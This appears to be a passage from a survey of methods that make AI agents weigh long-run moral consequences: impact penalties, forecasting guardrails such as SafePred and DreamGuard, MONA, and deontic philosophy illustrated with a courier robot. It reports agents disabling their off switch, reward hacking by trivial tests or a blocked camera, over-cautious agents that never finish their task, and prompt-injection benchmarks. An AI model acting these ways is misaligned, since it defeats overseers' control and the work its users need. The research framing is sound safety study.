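Turner and colleagues give an example with larger numbers. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Its only extra goal, staying on, is worth 1 per step. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately gives this goal a value of 250. Doing nothing for one step gives it 249, because the Q-value is the value of pursuing the goal from then on, which includes disabling the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1. Simulated inaction would lead to shutdown and a value of 0, so the penalty would be 250. In their experiments, the agent using the version without simulation disabled the switch.

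Simulating inaction can still leave damage unprevented. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open a door to leave a house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts this as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, inaction would also lead to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the agent with one that has done nothing since the start, the baseline that made the other agent put a rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and putting the vase back both cancel an effect of the agent's earlier actions. The designer wants only the first, but a baseline can't separate the two without some information about which effects are good.

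Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats does no extra damage, so the driver gets no penalty for it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to choose the baseline for each task.

### The price of caution

An agent that values its options too highly may stop doing its job. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of its extra goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1, and the net reward was 1 minus the penalty's weight. Finishing still earned 0.33 points at their usual weight of 0.67, but the agent never finished at any weight above 1.

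The safe set can paralyse an agent even more easily, because the program deletes a state if anything bad *may* happen there, however unlikely. Suppose that at every junction there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody will step out and leave the courier with no clean option. The program rules out every junction, and then every street that leads only to junctions. If the courier can stay at the depot, it will, like the Pac-Man agent that never left its starting point.

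The designer can instead allow a small risk, but has to choose the period it covers. A limit of 0.1% per step allows the robot a 63% chance of at least one forced violation over 1,000 steps. Limiting the risk over the whole delivery avoids this, but requires the same kind of running record as a per-run limit on moral cost.

Keeping options open also preserves bad ones. Suppose a courier robot begins its round with a copy of a customer's house key. Returning the key counts as a loss because the robot can then reach fewer places. Measures that penalise only losses also don't discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, since doing so gives it more options. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments, when the comparison was with an agent that had never acted, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change did not. But penalising any change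 also discourages improvements, such as clearing a blocked path.

These methods are also hard to use outside small worlds. A city with 1,000 locations, one robot and 20 pedestrians has 1,000²¹ possible arrangements, or 10⁶³, and the basic algorithm must consider each one. The water tank game had only 602 states because the model left out everything that didn't affect the rules. Krakovna and colleagues' exact method for future tasks ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network could handle that puzzle, but it still jammed about one box per episode.

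Recent methods scale by estimating feasibility instead of calculating it, so they lose the guarantee. Keswani and colleagues' feasibility model, for example, handled simulated robots and vehicles but failed to flag many dangerous steps. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to AI agents by replacing its Q-values with scores from any set of evaluators, which removes the need to learn a Q-value for every extra goal. It reports substantially fewer ethical violations in the MACHIAVELLI games with little loss of reward. But unlike a Q-value, which includes later consequences by definition, an evaluator's score includes them only if the evaluator can predict them.

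## Forecasting consequences before an agent acts

An evaluator that can predict consequences gives a designer another way to make an agent look ahead. Before the agent acts, the evaluator forecasts where the action will lead and adds the expected wrongs to the action's score:

score(s, a) = c(s, a) + L̂(s, a)

c(s, a) is the moral cost of the action itself, and L̂(s, a) is the evaluator's forecast of the moral costs that will follow. If the forecast accounts for the crossing, the fast road scores 3, trespassing scores 1 and waiting scores 0. The program can subtract a penalty based on this score from the Q-value, as the artificial conscience does, without the courier having to learn a long-run cost. The courier can then avoid the crossing on its first trip, whereas the learning courier committed three grave wrongs while its estimate was rising.

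The evaluator has to get its knowledge of consequences elsewhere. Language models are an obvious source, because their training text describes what tends to happen when people delete files or share passwords.

### How SafePred checks an action

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. In one example, an agent is setting up a software project and changes the computer's own version of the programming language Python to get the code to run. The project works, but other programs that relied on the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the system. A guardrail (a program that checks an agent's actions and can stop them) would probably allow the change as a harmless upgrade if it judged only the present action.

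Before the task starts, a language model turns written safety documents into a list of policies, and the agent writes a plan. The list also includes a general policy that every action should serve the task. SafePred then handles each step as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A second language model, called the world model, receives the action along with a description of the screen, the task, the policies, the plan and up to seven recent steps.
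3. The world model predicts the short-term outcome, which is what will change on the screen.
4. It predicts the long-term outcome in words: whether the action helps or hinders the task, and whether it creates obstacles or changes that are hard to undo.
5. It lists the policies the action would violate, with reasons, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score.
6. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the world model explains the danger and suggests an alternative, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action.

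The program limits the number of attempts, but the published algorithm has no instruction for what happens when they run out. A courier already at the crossing could use up all its attempts, since every action it proposed would violate a policy.

The long-term prediction is a single judgement, not a simulation of each later step. Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable, partly because an attacker or a change in the environment can interfere at any stage. In one case, an agent was about to run a command that needed an administrator's password. The world model predicted that the agent would type the placeholder "password", which might be exposed in logs or stored scripts. After the warning, the agent stopped and waited for a person to enter the password.

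SafePred's risk score includes more than moral costs. Under the general policy, an agent that keeps repeating a useless click also commits a violation. This probably helps explain why SafePred improved task success as well as safety.

### Tests against guardrails that judge the present action

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the agent. They used two categories from OS-Harm, with 100 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Some tasks contain malicious instructions planted by an attacker, and in others the agent may misbehave unprompted. In WASP, the malicious instructions are planted on websites. They mainly compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, which checks the agent's current output against the policies and gives corrective feedback. Both methods used the same language model.

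| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies listed in the prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

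SafePred did best in every column, but these totals are weak evidence of foresight because Chen and colleagues class every WASP task and 56 of the OS-Harm tasks as short-term risks. In the other 44 OS-Harm tasks, the agent broke a policy three times without a guardrail, three times with HarmonyGuard, and never with either SafePred or the general safety prompt.

With the prompt, the agent completed only one of the 44 long-term tasks, compared with 10 without a guardrail. The paper gives SafePred's success rate on these tasks as 35.0%, but this repeats the figure for all 100 tasks, and the short-term results imply 11 successes out of 44. SafePred therefore prevented three violations without reducing the number of completed tasks, which is encouraging, but three cases are too few to show that forecasting was the reason. Three of the 44 tasks ended in a violation when the researchers removed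 the long-term prediction, and two did when they removed the short-term prediction instead.

On OS-Harm, the agent processed nearly twice as much text with SafePred as without a guardrail and took about three times as long. It was just as slow with HarmonyGuard. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

### A small model in place of a language model

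A language model that reasons about every click is too slow for many uses. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace it with a small recurrent network that updates a numerical summary of the run at each step. Before the agent acts, the network predicts how the proposed action would change the summary. It uses this prediction to estimate both the risk that the action will cause immediate harm and the risk that the run is heading towards harm later.

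To train the second estimate, the researchers marked the first harmful step in each unsafe run and gave the steps before it a target that shrinks with distance:

target = e^(−(k − 1)/ρ) for a step k steps before the harm

DreamGuard sets the target to 0 for any step more than a fixed number of steps before the harm. If ρ were 2, the last three steps before the harm would have targets of 0.37, 0.61 and 1. These targets have much the same form as a discounted long-run cost with a fixed horizon, so DreamGuard also gives little or no weight to distant harms.

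The program blocks an action if the immediate risk is high. It puts the action on hold if a combined score, which includes recent averages of the later risk, is high. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the program sets the thresholds so that only that share of known safe runs exceeds them.

DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests. Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on runs from SafetyDrift, the project behind the earlier example of leaked login details. They then tested it on other SafetyDrift runs and on three benchmarks it wasn't trained on.

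| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 steps ahead. On ASSE-Security, it did so in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. Many harms in ASSE-Security are immediate and give less warning, but false alarms rose on other benchmarks, especially AgentDojo, which shows that the thresholds did not transfer well.

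Lin and colleagues also ran DreamGuard on ASSE-Security without the step that predicts an action's effect. It caught about as many unsafe runs (76.1%, against 77.2% with the step), but false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. In this test, looking one step ahead helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

SafePred flagged only 37.0% of the unsafe SafetyDrift runs in this comparison and wrongly flagged 44.4% of the safe ones. These figures come from the developers of a rival system and measure only whether a guardrail raises an alarm. They don't reflect SafePred's ability to help the agent find a better plan, which DreamGuard lacks.

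### Where forecasts help and where they fail

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined the steps between a forecast and a safer action. They first tested the same agents in three arrangements. In one, the agent had no forecast. In another, it could consult a world model but did not have to follow the advice. In the third, the world model acted as a gate, as in SafePred, and the agent had to revise any action the gate rejected.

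Four language models served as agents, and each also served as its own forecaster. HarnessAudit has digital office tasks with rules about permissions and private information, and it scores safety from 0 to 100. IS-Bench has simulated household tasks, and its figures below are the percentages of runs in which the agent both completed the task and passed the safety checks.

| Agent | Office safety: no forecast | Advice | Gate | Household safe success: no forecast | Advice | Gate |
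|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The gate improved safety in the office tasks for all four agents, a more favourable result than the paper's title suggests. But task completion scores fell from 85.7 to 77.3 for GLM-5.3-Flash and from 89.8 to 85.2 for GPT-5.6-Terra. In the household tasks, only Gemini-3.7-Flash clearly gained from the gate. With the gate, the models also processed 6.3 times as much text in the office tasks and 3.2 times as much in the household tasks.

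Advice had little effect, partly because the agents seldom asked for it. They consulted the forecaster in 25 to 47% of office runs and at most 16% of household runs. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower with advice available than without. Forecasts can't have caused that drop, so differences of about this size may be noise. When agents asked for advice in the office tasks, they nearly always changed their next action, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0 to 20%.

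Zhao and colleagues next tested seven models as forecasters on recorded runs. Given the situation and the proposed action, each model predicted whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. Several models found far fewer of the risky actions when predicting the later action. Their overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions were safe. If 5% of actions are risky, a forecaster that labels every action safe is right 95% of the time.

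This is a hard test of foresight because the forecaster also has to guess what the recorded agent did later. A model might correctly predict that the fast road leads to a dangerous crossing and still lose marks because the recorded courier turned back. But a guardrail in use faces the same difficulty, since the danger of an action depends on what the agent does next.

The researchers then altered the forecasts to test whether the agents used the content. For Qwen3.5-27B on the office tasks, they replaced the gate's explanations with irrelevant sentences but kept its verdicts. Safety rose by 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. The verdicts were evidently enough to block unsafe actions, and the explanations mainly helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task. When the researchers also reversed the verdicts, the safety score reached 90.1, but task completion fell to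 13.7. An agent that completes so few tasks has few chances to break a rule, like the Pac-Man agent that never left its starting point.

In the last version, a program tried each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. The safety score was 84.7, no better than the 85.1 with ordinary forecasts, and later violations still occurred. Zhao and colleagues conclude that correctly predicting the result of a single action does not make the whole run safe. For the courier, trying the turn onto the fast road would correctly show an empty road. The same check should still catch a later violation when the agent proposes it, unless the checks miss it or every remaining option involves a violation. The overall scores do not show which of these explains the later violations.

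Some agents also treated a favourable forecast as permission to stop checking. In one office task, the agent published a document without further checks after a forecast of zero risk. In a household task, the agent tried a precaution the gate had suggested, found it was impossible, and went back to the risky action.

### The price of a wrong forecast

A wrong forecast can delay a task, but it can also lead an agent to commit a small wrong without justification. Suppose the yard's owner is away, so the courier must either take the fast road or trespass. By the earlier calculation, trespassing reduces expected wrongdoing only if p, the probability that the road leads to a grave wrong, is above one third.

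A forecast error matters only if the estimate and the true value of p fall on opposite sides of one third. If p is 0.2 and the evaluator estimates 0.4, the courier trespasses needlessly. The penalty is 1, when the road's expected penalty was 0.6, so the error adds 0.4 units of expected wrongdoing. If p is 0.5 and the evaluator estimates 0.3, the courier takes the road and adds 0.5 units. An estimate of 0.9 when p is 0.4 does no harm, because trespassing is the right choice at either value.

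The break-even probability is the moral penalty for the small wrong divided by the penalty for the grave wrong it might prevent. If the designer sets the grave wrong's penalty at 100 instead of 3, the break-even probability drops from one third to 1%. The evaluator then has to distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%, which is far harder than recognising that a road is dangerous. The calculation also assumes that trespassing removes the danger completely. If trespassing leaves a probability q of the grave wrong, then with the penalty of 3 it is justified only if p − q is greater than one third, where p is the probability without trespassing.

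False alarms matter most when danger is rare. Suppose the road is dangerous on 50 of 1,000 trips, and each of those 50 leads to a grave wrong, so always taking the road incurs a total penalty of 150 units. The courier gets an alarm and trespasses whenever it sounds. The table uses DreamGuard's best and worst error rates only as examples of how accurate such an alarm might be.

| Alarm | Times it sounds | Share of alarms that are real | Total moral cost |
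|---|---|---|---|
| None (always take the road) | 0 | – | 150 |
| Accuracy as on SafetyDrift | 83 | 58% | 89 |
| Accuracy as on AgentDojo | 318 | 12% | 352 |

The first alarm cuts wrongdoing by about 40%. The second catches over three-quarters of the dangerous trips but more than doubles wrongdoing, because most of the courier's trespasses prevent nothing. An alarm justifies trespassing only if more than a third of its warnings are real.

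If the owner is at home and the courier can respond to an alarm by waiting, a false alarm lowers the courier's task return by 6 points but causes no wrongdoing. A designer can therefore accept many more false alarms from a guardrail that makes the agent pause than from one that makes it commit a lesser wrong, provided the pause does no harm.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A forecast can also replace the agent's own long-term planning during training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this method, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of its whole expected return, a MONA agent learns to maximise only

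r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a written rule, but must not base that estimate on what happened after the action.

Farquhar and colleagues want a short-sighted optimiser because a far-sighted one can discover strategies that nobody understands. Their example is the Go program AlphaGo, which in 2016 played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A strange move that helps win at Go is a good one, because the reward is for winning. But the reward in most tasks is only a rough measure of what people want, and a strange strategy may earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the measure, a problem called reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues are most concerned about hacks that need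 several steps, none of which looks wrong alone.

One of their experiments has just two steps. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first writes tests for a programming problem and earns a reward if they are correct. It then writes the program and earns a reward for passing its own tests. The hack is to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all have the same answer.

MONA removes the incentive to write trivial tests. Suppose, for illustration, that correct tests earn 1 point whether they are thorough or trivial, and the agent earns another point if the program then passes them. The program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. An ordinary agent expects 1.6 points from thorough tests and 2 from trivial ones, so it learns to write trivial tests. A MONA agent ignores the second reward when it writes the tests. If the overseer adds 0.5 points for thorough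 tests, they are worth 1.5 points to the MONA agent, while trivial tests are worth 1.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. On average, the ordinary agents earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. In a third environment, a small grid world, ordinary agents learned to block a camera so they could collect a reward twice, and MONA again prevented the hack. They also found that multi-step hacks can return if the approval depends on observed outcomes.

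Li and colleagues object to myopic evaluation, in which the moral score ignores what an action leads to. In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues recommend myopic optimisation as a safeguard. The agent considers only its present score, because the overseer has already considered the future.

The courier example shows that the two are independent. Suppose an overseer's approval of each course of action equals its forecast task return minus 10 points per unit of forecast moral cost. The fast road scores −20, trespassing scores −1 and waiting scores 4, so even a courier that considers only this approval waits. If the overseer instead subtracts only the moral cost of the action itself, the fast road scores 10 and the courier takes it.

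Under MONA, the agent's foresight is only as good as the overseer's. If the overseer doesn't know about the crossing, the courier takes the fast road. An agent with a learned long-run penalty would discover the danger after a few disasters, but a MONA overseer is not supposed to base its approval on such outcomes. The agent will also miss good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate, and it can still learn to mislead the overseer within a single step, for instance by flattery. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend training the systems of the time with MONA, both for these reasons and because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

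### The computational cost of moral foresight

Even an evaluator with perfect knowledge could not compare every possible future. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, imagines an oracle that instantly gives the moral value of any plan. An agent that wants the best plan still has to ask about each one, because the value of two actions together may differ from the sum of their separate values. With n actions, each used at most once, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. There are many more if order matters, as it does when choosing whether to ask permission before or after crossing a yard.

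| Available actions | Combinations | Ordered plans |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

One SafePred call takes roughly 8 seconds. If checking a plan took that long, the 64 plans in the first row would take over eight minutes, and the ordered plans in the second row would take about two and a half years. At DreamGuard's 25 milliseconds per check, the second row would take nearly three days. The third row would take about 210 years even at a billion checks per second.

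The backward calculation described earlier avoids listing plans by storing one value for each state. But the number of states also grows very quickly, as in the example of the city with 20 pedestrians, and the calculation works only if the agent can see which state it is in. A courier that can't see round the corner has to plan for every state it might be in. Planning under this uncertainty for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists do not expect to find a method that always solves such problems quickly. Stenseke reports that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps has no limit, which means that no program can find the best policy in every case.

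Estimating a single probability such as p can be just as hard. The calculation is easy if the causes form a chain, for example if rain delays the courier, the delay makes it hurry, and hurrying leads to a collision. When many causes affect one another, exact calculation is intractable in general, and Stenseke cites proofs that even finding a good approximation can be intractable.

These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out useful forecasts for a courier with three routes. Stenseke concludes from them that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results give a designer a reason to settle for a good plan, but they don't guarantee that the agent can find one quickly, or that a plan it finds is close to the best.

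Checking a plan against rules takes much less computation than forecasting its consequences. Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues showing that a program can decide whether a plan obeys rules about its individual actions in time proportional to the plan's length, whereas a utilitarian judgement of the same plan is PSPACE-complete. This is a computational argument for per-action penalties, but Stenseke points out that the speed depends on knowledge someone has already gathered. For example, someone had to find out where the fast road leads before an agent could quickly apply a rule against taking it.

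## Moral objections to adding up an agent's wrongs

A long-run moral penalty is a sum, so an agent can sometimes lower it by committing one wrong now to avoid a larger total later. For example, when the yard's owner is away, the courier trespasses to stay off the fast road. Many moral philosophers deny that an agent may commit one wrong to avoid committing others. Even those who think it may disagree about which later wrongs belong in the sum and when an agent is to blame for them.

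### Doing one wrong to avoid several

Most people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person even if this is the only way to stop somebody else from killing two. Philosophers call such a prohibition a deontic constraint. It can look paradoxical, because if killing is bad, morality should presumably favour fewer killings. A common reply is that constraints are agent-relative, meaning that they give each person a reason not to kill rather than a reason to reduce the total number of killings. The opposing view treats respect for rights as a good to maximise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* traces the nickname for this view, "utilitarianism of rights", to Robert Nozick.

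A long-run moral penalty is agent-relative too, since it counts only the agent's own wrongs. The courier gets no credit for trespassing to stop another robot from running somebody over. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, considers the case where the later wrongs would be the agent's own. Johnson asks whether someone may kill one person to prevent herself from killing five, and argues that agent-relativity alone gives her no guidance. Johnson rejects the view that people may violate constraints to minimise their own total violations, and proposes constraints relative to the time of action as well as to the agent.

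In *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, Hammerton (2020) uses promises to distinguish readings of a constraint. Sylvia has made comparable promises to Asha, Beth and César. In one version, all three are due now, and she can keep either the promise to César or the other two. In the other, the promise to César is due now and the others next week, but because of an unforeseen complication, keeping the promise to César will force her to break the other two. Under every rule in the table, Sylvia must not break a promise just to stop other people from breaking theirs, but the rules differ on what she should do when her own promises conflict.

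| Rule | All promises due now | César's due now, the others next week |
|---|---|---|
| Do not break promises | Wrong either way | Wrong either way |
| Do not break promises you are able to keep | No verdict | No verdict |
| Minimise your own promise-breaking | Break César's | Break César's |
| At each moment, minimise your promise-breaking at that moment | Break César's | Keep César's |

(The second rule gives no verdict if "able" means able to keep all three promises together.)

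The last two rules correspond to the two kinds of moral penalty. An agent that follows the third rule minimises its total wrongdoing over the long run, without discounting later wrongs. An agent that follows the fourth minimises the wrong done by its present action, as it would under a per-action penalty that scales with severity and takes priority over the task. On the time-relative view, a moral constraint should therefore be short-sighted in the way that Li and colleagues criticise.

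Hammerton points out that the fourth rule needs a supplement. If someone can do something today that will stop her from breaking a promise tomorrow, and nothing else is at stake, she acts wrongly by not doing it, even though she breaks no promise today. A designer could add this supplement by making the agent compare present moral penalties first and use later ones only to break ties. The courier would then wait for permission, because waiting and taking the fast road both have a present penalty of 0 and only the road leads to a wrong. If the owner were away, however, the courier would refuse to trespass and would instead take the road and commit the grave wrong.

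Cote (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, takes the opposite side. People have a duty to violate fewer rights now, Cote argues, when this is necessary to keep them from violating more rights of at least equal importance later. The argument rests on widely accepted requirements of consistent choice. To see why consistency is a problem for the time-relative view, suppose a designer tries a compromise that multiplies the moral cost of the present action by a number k:

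score(s, a) = k · c(s, a) + L(a)

With k = 1, this is the ordinary long-run moral cost, and as k grows it approaches the time-relative rule. Let k be 4. At the depot, the trespass and the grave wrong both lie in the future, so the courier compares 1 with 3 and plans to trespass. At the gate, trespassing is the present action and counts as 4, so the courier takes the road instead, although it has learned nothing new. Economists call this present bias. People show it when they plan to start saving next month, then put it off again when the month arrives.

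Hammerton draws a consequentialist conclusion from Sylvia's case. By common sense, she should break one promise and keep two, but the first two rules don't help her choose. Hammerton therefore argues that if there are constraints at all, they must be rules for minimising something. An agent-relative consequentialist can accept this by holding that a broken promise is worse from Sylvia's point of view if she breaks it herself. An earlier thesis, *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (Hammerton, 2017), gives an opponent two alternatives, which are to leave people without advice where common sense offers some or to adopt a counterintuitive principle against adding wrongs together.

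Critics also object to counting one's own wrongs more heavily than other people's. Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, describes someone who has deliberately injured a patient and can now save either that patient or two others whom somebody else injured in the same way. Emet finds it self-centred to disfavour the death of one's own victim more than the deaths of the other two. A fleet of courier robots would have a similar fault if each robot minimised only its own total of wrongs. A robot would not cross a lawn to warn two others about a dangerous crossing, because their wrongs don't count in its total. The designer could add up the wrongs of the whole fleet, but would then have adopted a utilitarianism of rights within it.

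Emet thinks a constraint is easier to defend by appealing to the victim than to the agent's record. On one Kantian argument, if people may use someone as a mere means whenever this reduces the number of such uses, then nobody has a right against being used this way. Emet does not claim that the argument succeeds. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, also justifies constraints by the relation between the agent and the would-be victims. These reasons seem to apply whether the agent or someone else would commit the later wrongs, since either way the person harmed now is harmed to protect others.

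This may explain why the courier's trespass seems acceptable and a killing with the same structure does not. The owner of the yard loses little, might well have agreed, and can be compensated, while someone who is killed loses everything. But Hammerton means the argument to cover all constraints, including the one against killing. Anyone who accepts it for promises must therefore either find a relevant difference between breaking promises and killing, or agree that killing one person now is better than killing several later.

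A threshold could provide the difference. On a moderate view, an agent may break a constraint only to prevent enough harm, and the amount required may be far greater for killing than for trespass. In the formula above, the designer would set a separate k for each kind of wrong. With k = 2 for trespass, the courier would trespass only if the chance of a grave wrong on the road was above two thirds, instead of one third. For killing, the designer might want a k so large that no later benefit could justify a killing, but Emet considers such an absolute limit implausible because it would forbid one killing even to save all sentient life. Any k above 1 can also produce the change of plan at the gate.

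The severity labels in the Infocom games cannot determine the value of k. Breaking a window and injuring a person both have severity 2. Few people would object to an agent that breaks one window now to avoid breaking two later, but injuring one person to avoid injuring two is much more doubtful. The labels are *pro tanto*, meaning they record only that an act has a bad aspect. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish badness and the strength of reasons, which come in degrees, from wrongness, which does not. Adding up severities can therefore show a designer which course is worse, but not which courses are wrong. Someone has to decide separately which kinds of wrong the agent may commit to avoid others.

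### What the agent would do and what it could do

Sylvia cannot keep all her promises, but someone who claims that she must kill one person to stop herself from killing five could perhaps kill nobody. The second case raises the question of whether an agent should treat its own avoidable misconduct as a given when it plans.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) contains the standard example. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best course is to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, even though he is able to. That would be worse than declining and leaving the review to someone less qualified.

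Possibilists think the professor should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he should decline, because of what would happen if he accepted. Actualists agree that he ought to accept *and* write the review, but they deny that a duty to do two things together implies a duty to do the first regardless of whether the second will follow.

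An estimate of long-run moral cost for the current policy is actualist, and an estimate for the least wrongful continuation is possibilist. In the variant where the courier can turn back at the crossing, even a possibilist would have the courier wait for permission, because turning back earns nothing. The two views disagree about the choice if the courier can also stop at the crossing until it is safe and still deliver the medicine for a return of 6.

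| Course | Moral cost | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Take the road and stop at the crossing | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for permission | 0 | 4 |
| Take the road and drive on | 3 | 10 |

If the robot would drive on, it is in the professor's position. A possibilist would send it down the road because it could stop, and an actualist would make it wait.

The actualist's advice is safer for a robot whose behaviour will not change before the delivery, but it can let an agent use its own bad disposition as an excuse. Suppose the owner is away, so the robot can only take the road or trespass. It could take the road, stop at the crossing and do no wrong, but because it would in fact drive on, the actualist calculation favours trespassing. The owner could fairly object that the robot needed the yard only because it was going to misbehave on the road. By the same reasoning, a violent person could justify one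 assault because it prevents her from committing several others.

Douglas Portmore's securitism falls between the two, holding that a future action counts as an option now only if the agent's present attitudes, such as a firm intention, would secure it. The professor should accept and resolve to write the review if resolving today would lead him to write it, but decline if his resolve would fade whatever he intended today. On these terms, the courier can take the road if a program can commit it in advance to stopping, as the enforced fallback policy described earlier does.

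Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen defend a hybrid view with two kinds of "ought". Roughly, the professor is morally obliged to accept and write the review, but the practical advice, given his faults, is to decline. A designer can similarly use both estimates. If the road has a penalty of 0 under the least wrongful continuation and 3 under the current policy, the designer should train the robot to stop, and keep it off the road until it has learned.

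The designer could also forbid the robot to commit a wrong now unless no behaviour could avoid the later wrongs. This would rule out the trespass in the last example, because the robot could take the road and stop. But if the training fails and the robot drives on, the moral penalty is 3 instead of 1, and the people at the crossing suffer because the designer refused to accept an excuse for the trespass.

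### Wrongs an agent brings on itself

At the original crossing, the robot courier cannot stop and can only do the least harm still possible. A designer might set the moral penalty for every forced violation to 0, because it may seem unfair to penalise a robot for choosing its best option. The long-run penalty for the fast road would then also drop to 0, and the robot would take that road for its return of 10.

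Ruth Barcan Marcus's *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) offers a reason to hold the agent to a higher standard. Marcus argues that a moral code is consistent if people could obey all of it in some possible circumstances, even if they sometimes face real dilemmas under it. She compares such a code to a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict if one player turns up a black two and the other a red ace, but with a lucky shuffle the players could go through the whole pack without a conflict. Marcus concludes that people should arrange their lives and institutions to avoid conflicts of duty as far as they can. On this principle, the courier should stay off the road, and a dispatcher should not promise two customers the same delivery slot.

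Hammerton places the wrong in the earlier act. If Sylvia recklessly made more promises than she could keep, she did wrong when she made them, and she does the right thing when she later breaks as few as possible. A critic might reply that she deserves further blame for breaking them. Hammerton answers with the case of someone who confesses in advance that he will have to break a promise through his own fault, offers to make amends, and is forgiven. When he then breaks the promise, further blame seems inappropriate. Marcus would disagree with part of this, because she thinks guilt can be appropriate even for someone who did the best she could in a dilemma.

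Conflicts that an agent did not cause seem to call for different treatment from those it did. Neufeld gives the example of a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. The parent ought to speed, and there is no reason to punish her for it. If the agent caused the conflict, Neufeld suggests that designers might want to punish every remaining option, by different amounts. The method used in the Pac-Man experiments does not make this distinction. When one rule outranks another, an agent that obeys the stronger rule counts as fully compliant, however the conflict arose. Punishing agents for conflicts they did not cause would also create problems, since an ambulance robot penalized every time it had to speed might learn to avoid emergency calls.

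A designer can separate the two cases by charging each action only for the wrongdoing it adds to what was already unavoidable. Write m(s) for the lowest expected moral cost that any behaviour could achieve from state s. Then

charge(s, a) = c(s, a) + E[m(s′)] − m(s)

At the start of the delivery, the courier can avoid all wrongdoing, so m is 0. The fast road leads to a crossing where m is 3, so the charge for taking it is 0 + 3 − 0 = 3. At the crossing, the charge is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0. For the parent, suppose speeding is a wrong of size 1, letting the child die is a wrong of size 50, and the child would die on a slower journey. Once the child is ill, m is 1, so the charge for speeding is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and the charge for keeping to the limit is 0 + 50 − 1 = 49.

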